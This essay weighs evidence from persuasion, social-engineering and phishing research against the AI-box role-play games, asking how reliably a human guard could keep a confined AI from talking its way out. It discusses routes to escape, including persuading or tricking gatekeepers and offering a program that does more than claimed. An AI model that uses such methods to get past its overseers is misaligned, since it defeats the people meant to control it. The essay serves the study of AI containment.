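Charles Kiesler studied how commitment affects people's responses to opposing arguments. In a field study he and his colleagues published in 1971, some women signed a petition in favour of giving high-school pupils information about birth control. The next day, a leaflet attacking that position went to some of the signers and to women who had not signed. The leaflet made the signers more willing to work for the cause and the other women less willing. In an earlier experiment, Kiesler and Joseph Sakumura paid students either one dollar or five to record a speech supporting a view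 they already held. Those paid five dollars were later persuaded more by an opposing message, perhaps because they could tell themselves that they had spoken for the money.

These results support the doubt that Hal Finney raised about the first two AI-box games. A gatekeeper who has chosen for their own reasons to tell many people "I will not let you out" should be harder to persuade than one who has said it to get a game started. The experiments do not show whether such a commitment would hold against an opponent who knows about it and can argue against keeping it.

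In the experiment most like guarding something, Thomas Moriarty (1975) had an assistant put down a blanket and a radio next to a sunbather on a beach and then go for a walk. A second assistant picked up the radio and hurried off. When the first assistant had asked the sunbather to watch the things, 19 of 20 people stopped the thief, compared with only 4 of 20 without the request.

With 20 people in each group, the true rate could be anywhere from 75 to nearly 100 per cent in one group and from 6 to 44 per cent in the other. Even so, a single word of agreement to a stranger made a large difference. The sunbathers had made an explicit commitment, knew what they were guarding and could see somebody taking it. The experiment did not test whether they would still have protected the radio if the thief had first spent two hours explaining why he should have it.

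### Locks

People can break a promise if they can bear the shame. Precommitment can go further by making it expensive or impossible to change their minds later, and economists have tested how well this works for people who want protection from their own future decisions.

In the Philippines, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered bank customers an account that barred withdrawals until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so the restriction was its only attraction. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) accepted. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone assigned to the offer, including those who declined, than in the control group.

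Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested precommitment with Filipino smokers. Smokers could pay money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got the money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11 per cent accepted. Smokers who had received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who had not, and the difference remained in surprise tests after a year.

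If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, the contract raised their chance of passing by about 3 ÷ 0.11, or 27 percentage points. That is a large effect for an addiction treatment, but it also implies that most of the people who staked their own money still failed, unless nearly a quarter of them would have quit anyway. Smokers who signed the contract could still smoke if they were willing to lose their deposit, whereas the savings account kept customers from withdrawing their money early even if they changed their minds.

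The AI-box gatekeeper who loses ten or twenty dollars by yielding has a contract like the smokers', but with a much smaller stake. The low take-up of the smokers' contract matters too, because people who accept a restriction on themselves already suspect that they may give in, and someone who is certain of refusing has no reason to accept one. Where other people's safety is at stake, an organisation can impose restrictions on its guards without waiting for them to volunteer.

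### Hardware keys, call-backs and second signatures

A hardware security key is a small device that a person plugs into a computer or holds against a phone to log in. It creates a separate secret for each website and uses it only at that site's exact address, which the browser supplies. An employee who is completely fooled by a forged page at a slightly different address may type in a password, but cannot give away the second login step, because the key does not work at that address.

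A real attack tested this at Cloudflare, an American internet company, in the summer of 2022. At least 76 employees received text messages that led to a false login page, and three entered their passwords. That is about 4 per cent of the known recipients, an ordinary rate for phishing. The attackers still could not get in, because every login also required a hardware key.

Google has reported similar results. In 2019 it said that codes sent by text message had stopped 76 per cent of targeted attempts to take over accounts and that prompts on the owner's phone had stopped 90 per cent. None of the users who relied only on security keys fell victim during the study. In 2018 Google said it knew of no successful phishing of its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring the keys in 2017. Google sells such keys, so it has an interest in these results. People who choose to use keys are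 also probably more careful than others, which may partly explain the result for users but not the result for employees, who had to use them.

Even with a lock, someone must be able to restore access when an employee loses the key. If a help-desk agent can register a new device after a telephone call, an attacker will ring the agent, as the intruders at Transport for London did to get a second login step reset. The agent then becomes the gatekeeper. This is an improvement if the help desk handles fewer requests and checks them more strictly, but the organisation still depends on someone to refuse.

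A call-back is a simpler precaution, in which the employee ends the call and rings the supposed colleague on a number from the organisation's own records. It works against an impostor because the employee no longer relies on the caller's word for who he is. It fails if the impostor has changed the number on file, as the caller in the Clorox case alledgedly did with the number for login codes. It would not have helped at Heartland, where the man giving the orders really was the bank's president. Published trials that measure how many frauds call-backs prevent are hard to find, so the case for them rests mainly on this reasoning.

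Two-person approval means no single employee can complete a dangerous action. If two people each give in to 10 per cent of false requests, independently of each other, both will give in to only 1 per cent. But people who hear the same story tend to make the same mistake. Suppose one false request in five convinces each person 46 per cent of the time, and the rest convince each person only 1 per cent of the time. Each person still gives in to 10 per cent overall, but both give in to about 4 per cent, four times as many as if their mistakes were independent.

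Heartland's rule failed for a different reason. The second employee on most of the wires worked for the man who had requested them. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine, but a review by Alain Koyama and colleagues (2020) found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors compared with a single check. One likely reason is that the second nurse often confirms what the first has said instead of working out the dose independently.

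These measures all treat an individual's refusal as something that will sometimes fail. The rules of the role-play exclude them.

### How far the rate should fall

We can convert an effect on an opinion scale into a rough rate of yielding if we assume that people's readiness to yield follows a bell curve, that everyone beyond a certain point gives in, and that a warning shifts the whole curve away from that point. The table applies three shifts to three rates of yielding among unwarned people. The smallest shift is Wood and Quinn's overall average. The largest is their average for topics that people felt involved in, and the middle one is that same average without the two extreme experiments.

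| Unwarned people who yield | After a shift of 0.38 | After a shift of 0.6 | After a shift of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 85% | 77% |
| 60% | 45% | 36% | 25% |
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 1.4% |

The office-key experiment at Twente can be used to check this method. The leaflet there reduced compliance from 62.5 to 37 per cent, a shift of 0.65, which is close to the figure in the middle column. This suggests that a warning can change what people do about as much as what they think, though one match does not validate the method.

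On these figures, a warning alone should reduce a moderate rate of yielding by between a quarter and three-fifths. Most warned people would still yield in situations where almost everyone does without a warning. Where few people yield, a warning would prevent more than half of the failures, but not all.

No comparable figure exists for commitment. If a firm promise produced another shift of 0.6, and the effects of warning and promise added up, a rate of 60 per cent would fall to about 17 per cent and a rate of 10 per cent to below 1 per cent. Moriarty's experiment with sunbathers suggests that the effect of commitment could be larger, while the studies of New Year resolutions and health students suggest that it is difficult to strengthen a resolve deliberately. The effects of warning and commitment may also overlap, because people who have made a promise are probably already on their guard.

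The estimates are least reliable for long conversations. In most of these experiments the persuasion lasted minutes and came from a text or a fixed script, so the persuader could not identify the most important objection and work on it. Even a small chance of giving in during each half-hour would add up over an evening, as it does over repeated calls to a help desk. That chance might rise as the persuader learned more, or fall as the gatekeeper got used to refusing.

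To measure whether a warning and a public promise help people resist a persuader, an experiment would need to randomly assign people to guard something with or without them, give everyone a real reason to keep it, and have a skilled persuader talk to each person for hours. The experiments on warnings, inoculation and commitment each include part of this design, but few combine even two parts.

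## What the cases share and how they compare with the role-play

Only the AI-box games have combined a warning, a stated resolve and hours of persuasion. The table compares those games with the main cases on the same questions. Its last column gives the share of attempts that succeeded or people who yielded, where counts exist.

| Case | Commitment beforehand | Warning | What the gatekeeper got wrong | Could consult others | Duration | At stake for the gatekeeper | Yielded |
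|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, San Diego | General advice about links | Yearly course | Sender and purpose | Yes | Seconds | Little | About 10% per message, 56% over eight months |
| Keys and software, Twente | A policy at most | None, or a leaflet | Who was asking | Yes | Minutes | Own office and computer | Unwarned: 59% (keys), 40% (software) |
| Passwords, US tax agency | Rule acknowledged every year | General | Who was asking | Yes, and some did | Minutes | Trouble at work | 35% to 71% |
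| Nurses, Hofling | Hospital rule, often ignored | None | Who was asking, and often the dose | No | Minutes | A patient's safety | 21 of 22 |
| Nurses, Rank and Jacobson | Professional duty | None | Who was asking | Yes | Minutes | A patient's safety | 2 of 18 |
| Clorox help desk (alleged) | Explicit rule | General | Who was asking | Yes | Minutes | Trouble at work | All 5 known calls, others unknown |
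| Xz Utils | None | None | What Jia Tan wanted | Yes, by email | Over two years | Relief from unpaid work | Once, failures unknown |
| Kansas bank president | Legal duty | A friend's, late | Whether the profits existed | Yes, but he ignored advice | Months | Savings, job and freedom | Once, failures unknown |
| Staged call, Chicago | None | None | Whether the agency existed | Yes | Minutes | Personal data | 52% of those reached, 15% on the strictest measure |
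| Church workshops, London | None | None specific | Some facts about the church | Hardly | Days | Career and way of life | 8% |
| Project Alpha | Scientific standards | 22 letters | Who the subjects were | Yes | Over a year | Reputation | One laboratory, for a time |
| AI-box games, 2002 | Stated resolve | Complete | Nothing about who was asking or what release meant | No | Two hours or more | $10 or $20 | 2 of 2 |
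| Later games for higher stakes | Weaker, mostly curiosity | Complete | The same | No | Not published | Thousands of dollars | 1 of 3 |

The last column mixes clicks, keys and changes of religion, so only large contrasts in it mean much.

### Patterns in the record

Outside the role-play and the London workshops, every gatekeeper in the table was wrong about who was asking or what that person meant to do. Opening a message about holiday policy, resetting a colleague's password and sharing work with a keen volunteer would all have been reasonable if the stories behind the requests had been true, so these people lacked correct information more than willpower. A true story would not have made the request reasonable for Hofling's nurses or Hanes, the Kansas banker. Twice the maximum dose is dangerous even if a real doctor orders it, and Hanes would still have been stealing if the profits had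 existed.

Research on fraud victims suggests the same. *The Psychology of Being Scammed* (Schneier, 2009) summarises a report by University of Exeter psychologists for Britain's Office of Fair Trading. They found that victims respond to cues that make an offer seem to come from an official body or an established business. The prospect of a huge prize also makes people less inclined to think hard about the message. This effect may describe Hanes's case better than any mistake about identity does.

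Success per attempt ranges from under 2 per cent, for the least convincing San Diego email, to 95 per cent for Dr Smith. Much of that variation occurs among similar people. In the same group of hospital employees, 2 per cent clicked on one message and 31 per cent on another. Compliance among nurses fell from 95 per cent to 11 per cent when the drug was familiar and they had colleagues to ask. So no single figure can describe how often people yield, and a gatekeeper's record against one kind of request is a poor guide to how they will respond to another.

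Consulting somebody helped when that person had information from outside the deception, as in the Kentucky restaurant, but not at the tax agency, where managers heard the same false story. Fixed procedures have a better record, because a hardware key or a marked spoon works even when everyone involved trusts the deceiver.

Almost no one in these cases had resolved to refuse, expected an attempt at persuasion, knew what the other side wanted and still gave in. A few tax officials came close, since they doubted the caller and changed their passwords anyway, but they were still unsure who was calling. Most of the church's Californian recruits also came close, since they knew what they were joining by the time they joined, but they had never resolved to stay out.

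An attacker who can pretend to be a colleague has no reason to admit to being an intruder, so attackers hardly ever ask openly to be let in, and nobody reports the requests that fail. The lack of such cases is therefore not good evidence that gatekeepers would refuse an open request.

Prisons may be the best everyday example of the missing combination, since officers know who their prisoners are and that many would like to leave. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the success rate of AI players at about half and describes this as surprising, because a few hours seem very little time to wear down a gatekeeper who can win by saying no. The essay imagines Yudkowsky in a real cell and suggests that the world would look different if people were so easy to persuade. That is a reasonable argument against a success rate of one half among real guards. It is weaker against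 a rate of one in a thousand, because prisons also have walls and several officers, and an officer who agreed to open a cell might not be able to open the gate.

### Vigilance, and trust by default

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than scholars have long assumed. Part of his argument is that people would have evolved to stop listening to others if doing so had usually harmed them. Because people rely on communication far more than chimpanzees do, he reasons, they must have ways of rejecting harmful messages. His earlier paper *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) reviews experiments showing that people compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and evaluate its arguments.

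He describes some of the evidence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. People who estimate the length of the Nile and then hear an equally informed person's estimate move only about a third of the way towards it. But most people change their minds when given a sound argument for the right answer to a logic puzzle, even if their first answer felt obviously correct. When people are tired or distracted, they mostly stop changing their minds rather than accept whatever they hear. Attempts at mass persuasion generally do badly. For example, the leaflets and automated calls of American presidential campaigns have a net effect close to zero.

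Mercier explains that advertisements and propaganda fail largely because the audience does not trust the source and the source has no time to argue. A lone gatekeeper has less protection, because a person with two hours and a keyboard can answer every objection. Mercier thinks that arguments, if they are strong enough, produce the most dramatic changes of mind. He also notes that nobody believes even a brother who advises them to fold at poker, because the brother gains if they do. The AI in the role-play likewise gains if the gatekeeper lets it out. On Mercier's account, the gatekeeper should therefore ignore the AI's promises, but might still accept an argument that they can check for themselves.

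Critics have mainly questioned how much protection vigilance gives. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that scholars have greatly exaggerated people's gullibility but finds it far less persuasive that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. The office-key case at Twente supports the reviewer, as does Mercier's own experience of giving twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a hospital doctor without money for a taxi.

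Timothy Levine, an American communication researcher, starts from the opposite assumption. According to his truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and they usually don't even consider that it might be a lie. Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* (2014) that this is a good thing, because communication would break down without it and most people are honest most of the time. Certain "triggers" can end the default and make people start looking for lies. He later presented the theory in full in the book *Duped*.

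Psychologists rely on this trust in their own experiments, many of which use an assistant who poses as another participant. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, points out that real participants almost never suspect it. People detect almost none of the lies they hear when nothing prompts them to think about deception.

A prompt does not help much if people can judge only by the speaker's manner. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, in which Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly judged 61 per cent of true statements and 47 per cent of lies. At those rates, someone who heard 1,000 statements, ten of them lies, would wrongly reject about 386 true statements and believe five of the lies. Someone who believed everything would make only ten mistakes. If all mistakes are equally bad,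 believing everything works better until about 45 per cent of statements are lies.

That calculation favours trust at a help desk but not in the role-play. The AI-box gatekeeper listens to one party with an obvious motive to lie, and never has to decide whether what it says is true, because refusal is the correct response either way. Levine and his colleagues also found that a warning reduces people's bias towards belief without removing it. People who are warned recognise more lies but fewer truths, so their overall accuracy stays about the same.

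Choosing more trusting or more suspicious guards would probably not improve their judgement either. Harkness (2020), in an article on Mercier's book, describes experiments in which the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi found that the most trusting people were also the best at judging whom to trust. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) reports that larger replications did not confirm this. In them, trusting people believed more of what they heard, true or false, and were no better at telling the difference.

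Mercier and Levine disagree about how people process messages, but they make similar predictions about impostors. When an impostor calls a help desk and claims to be a locked-out employee, the story fits everything the agent knows about the job. Both theories predict that the caller will get the password, because the agent will either check the story against that knowledge and find no conflict, as Mercier thinks, or not look for a conflict at all, as Levine thinks. Neither theory explains the tax officials who became suspicious and complied anyway. They may have found it awkward to refuse.

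Both theories also fit a low average success rate alongside serious individual failures. Suppose a criminal sends 1,000 people a message about a delayed parcel, and 30 of them happen to be waiting for one. If 60 per cent of those 30 believe the message, but only 1 per cent of the others do, it fools about 28 people, or 2.8 per cent. Most people are vigilant, as the average suggests, but a criminal who finds out who is waiting for a parcel can target those people and fool 60 per cent of them.

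### What a few secret games can show

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to compare the weight of the role-play with that of the record. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, and 75 per cent is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

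The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind, however striking it is.

A gatekeeper might release the AI for reasons that would not affect a real guard, such as caring little about ten dollars or hoping that a release will make people take the dangers of AI seriously. Let g be the chance of a release for such reasons, and let h be the chance that the AI player persuades a gatekeeper who would otherwise have refused. If the claim is true, the chance of a release is g + (1 − g)h. If the claim is false, suppose that h is zero, which favors the role-play as evidence. The chance of a release is then g.

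The following numbers are invented for illustration. If the self-prediction claim is true, people who say "never" must give way fairly often, so h is 30 per cent here. For the reliability claim, 10 per cent is enough, since few organisations would tolerate a guard who failed that often. Ten per cent is also reasonable for the takeover claim, because a human might seldom manage what a far more capable mind could do. If g is 30 per cent, the chance of a release under the self-prediction claim is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.51 ÷ 0.30, or 1.7, for one release and 1.7², or 2.89, for two. Two releases should therefore raise someone's confidence in the claim from 50 to 74 per cent.

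The next table shows how confident someone who started at 50 per cent should be, for three values of g. It covers the two games of 2002 and then all five games that Yudkowsky has described.

| Chance of release for reasons peculiar to the game (g) | Self-prediction, 2 releases in 2 | Self-prediction, 3 in 5 | Reliability or takeover, 2 in 2 | Reliability or takeover, 3 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
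| 5% | 98% | 99% | 89% | 95% |
| 30% | 74% | 71% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 59% | 46% | 53% | 50% |

The results depend far more on g than on the number of games. If g is 60 per cent, the five games together count slightly against the self-prediction claim, because two refusals are then more surprising than three releases. The columns for two games are the better guide to that claim because, at the time of those games, Yudkowsky played only against people who advocated boxing AI and said they could not imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them. These are the right people for testing the claim, whereas the three later gatekeepers were mostly curious.

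Nobody outside the games can estimate g well, because the conversations are secret. Someone who considers the three values equally likely should average the underlying probabilities, which gives 66 per cent for the self-prediction claim and 56 per cent for the other two. Simply averaging the first column gives 77 per cent, which is too high because it ignores that the two releases are themselves a reason to suspect that g is high.

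Ron Garret, a commenter on LessWrong, thought a secret payment was overwhelmingly the most probable explanation "from a strictly Bayesian point of view". He imagined the AI player sending the gatekeeper $500 and promising another $500 for announcing a release. A bribe would explain the result, but so would several other things, and Bayes' rule also requires a judgement about how likely Yudkowsky was to cheat in the first place. Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone. His two later defeats don't show whether he did, because a $500 bribe and an honest argument would both work less well on someone with thousands of dollars to lose. Garret's objection to secret protocols is stronger, because secrecy prevents outsiders from ruling out even an explanation as crude as his.

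More secret games would not help much, because the release rate does not show why gatekeepers gave way. A rate of about one half would be expected if g and h were both 30 per cent, but also if half of all gatekeepers gave way for reasons peculiar to the game and nobody was genuinely persuaded. Published totals can also be confusing. Tuxedage announces two victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but he was apparently the gatekeeper in one of them, so the AI escaped only once.

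A better design would strengthen the evidence more than a longer series would. If real stakes, public commitments and published transcripts could reduce g from 30 to 5 per cent, two releases would support the self-prediction claim more strongly than seven consecutive releases do at 30 per cent.

### How far the record moves the same claims

The cases in the record share many weaknesses, such as being selected for their success and involving unusual targets, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would exaggerate their weight. The next table therefore treats the whole record as a single piece of evidence, again starting from a probability of 50 per cent. Two claims appear in two versions each because the record bears much more directly on one version than on the other.

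| Claim | Chance of such a record if true | If false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, for an ordinary employee | 90% | 2% | 45 | 98% |
| Reliability, for a carefully chosen guard | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Self-prediction, for a disguised request | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Self-prediction, for an open request | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Takeover | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |

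The record would be hard to explain if ordinary employees were reliable, so the first row gives 2 per cent. Guards chosen and trained to confine something dangerous might do much better than ordinary employees, so the record would be less surprising if such guards were reliable. The figures for self-prediction are based on the students with phones, the Dutch academics and Hofling's respondents, who seriously misjudged what people would do. But many of the academics and nurses may have been wrong only about whether people would recognise a trick. The record is barely evidence for or against the takeover claim, because people could be easy to deceive even if no mind could persuade a person who was warned and resolved.

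These results depend on both the assumed chances and the starting confidence. If the chance of such a record with reliable chosen guards were 10 per cent instead of 30, confidence in the second claim would rise to 90 per cent, and if it were 60 per cent, confidence would rise only to 60. Someone who started with 10 per cent confidence would end at 83 per cent for ordinary employees, but only 25 per cent for chosen guards.

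On these numbers, the record supports the reliability claim much better than the role-play does. The role-play is slightly stronger evidence about people's assurances on an open request, at 66 per cent against 60. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's account and thinks his gatekeepers took the games seriously should use a low value of g. They would then be right to give the role-play more weight than the record on every claim except the two about ordinary employees and disguised requests. The comparison therefore depends largely on a judgement about two conversations that only Yudkowsky and his gatekeepers have read.

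### An argument from the record

The record can support a conclusion like Yudkowsky's without any help from the role-play. The argument runs as follows.

1. People whose refusal protected something have often given way to people of ordinary ability.
2. Somebody who wants to get past a guard can use whatever works, including a false story, and can often try more than once.
3. A chosen guard would not be so much better than the people in the record that the risk of failure became negligible.
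4. So nobody should rely on one person's refusal alone.

The first premise is secure. The second is true of most attackers, although an AI limited to a single text channel would have fewer disguises than a stranger on the telephone.

The third is the weakest, since nobody in the record was chosen for their ability to refuse. But it doesn't need strong support, because even a low failure rate adds up over repeated attempts. If a guard faces one serious attempt a day and gives in to one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 31 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. To keep the yearly risk down to 1 per cent, the guard could give in to no more than about one attempt in 36,000. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, testers would have to see about 110,000 attempts without a failure.

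A particular guard might be that good, and some people might never yield at all, but no employer could find out beforehand. So the conclusion holds even if the third premise is false for some guards, because an organisation shouldn't rely on a safeguard that nobody can verify when failure would do great harm. If the guard is protecting something less valuable, the organisation might reasonably accept the risk.

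The role-play's rules do not count a release that the AI player gets by trickery, so a defender of the role-play could object that most of this evidence is irrelevant. A help-desk worker who believes an impostor is no guide to a gatekeeper who understands exactly what the AI wants. The natural reply is that a real guard can be tricked and that reliability is what matters in practice, since a person who has lost control of something is no better off if the guard was tricked rather than persuaded.

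The reply successfully defends the reliability claim but gives up the other two claims. It also makes the problem easier to solve, because precautions such as call-backs can stop an impostor without making anyone better at refusing. Yudkowsky's list of possible future tests includes one in which the AI can also win by tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a dangerous gift, with a third party judging whether it has. Other variants require the AI to persuade a committee. Games like these would be closer to the cases in the record than the original games were.

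A confined AI could deceive its guard without using a false name, by offering a program that did more than the AI claimed. A guard who approved the program would be making a mistake like Lasse Collin's with Jia Tan.

Despite its faults, the role-play is the only test of a person who has been warned and has resolved to refuse, so its two games deserve attention even though they have no transcripts. But they support only a modest change of opinion, from 50 per cent to about two-thirds on the assumptions above, and they provide almost no evidence of how often such a person would yield.

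The rules also make the gatekeeper's position unlike a real guard's. If a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* said he would tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible and that he wanted to think about it overnight and discuss it with other people, neither of which the game allows. But the gatekeeper has to hold out for only one evening, while a real guard would have to hold out for years.

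### From human persuaders to more capable ones

Applying the argument to an AI far above human level also requires assuming that it would deceive and persuade people at least as well as humans do. This assumption is plausible, and it is enough for the reliability claim. If ordinary impostors can get past one employee, a more capable AI presumably can too, provided it has similar means of reaching that employee.

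The takeover claim needs a much stronger premise, that a more able persuader would succeed even with people who have been warned and are resolved to refuse, though human persuaders usually fail with them. *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on LessWrong, treats it as almost trivial that AI will eventually be vastly superhuman at persuasion, because it could discover each person's secrets, fears and desires. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI out-persuaded expert debaters by supplying more information per minute, but that advantage may matter little with someone who has decided to refuse whatever they are told.

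An invented example shows how much depends on the size of an improvement in persuasive skill. Suppose human persuaders succeed with 1 per cent of warned and resolved guards, and guards' resistance follows a bell curve. A persuader whose skill shifted the curve by one standard deviation would succeed with about 9 per cent, rising to 37 per cent for a shift of two and 75 per cent for a shift of three. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's general ability into such a shift, and the record contains no evidence about it because it covers only human persuaders and a few AI systems at roughly their level.

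The bell curve may also be the wrong model. Another commenter on the same AI-box game would respond to every offer by conceding that the AI might be right and refusing anyway. If 40 guards in 100 could keep that up, better arguments would get an AI past at most the other 60. To estimate how many guards could do this, researchers would have to test people who had something real to protect.
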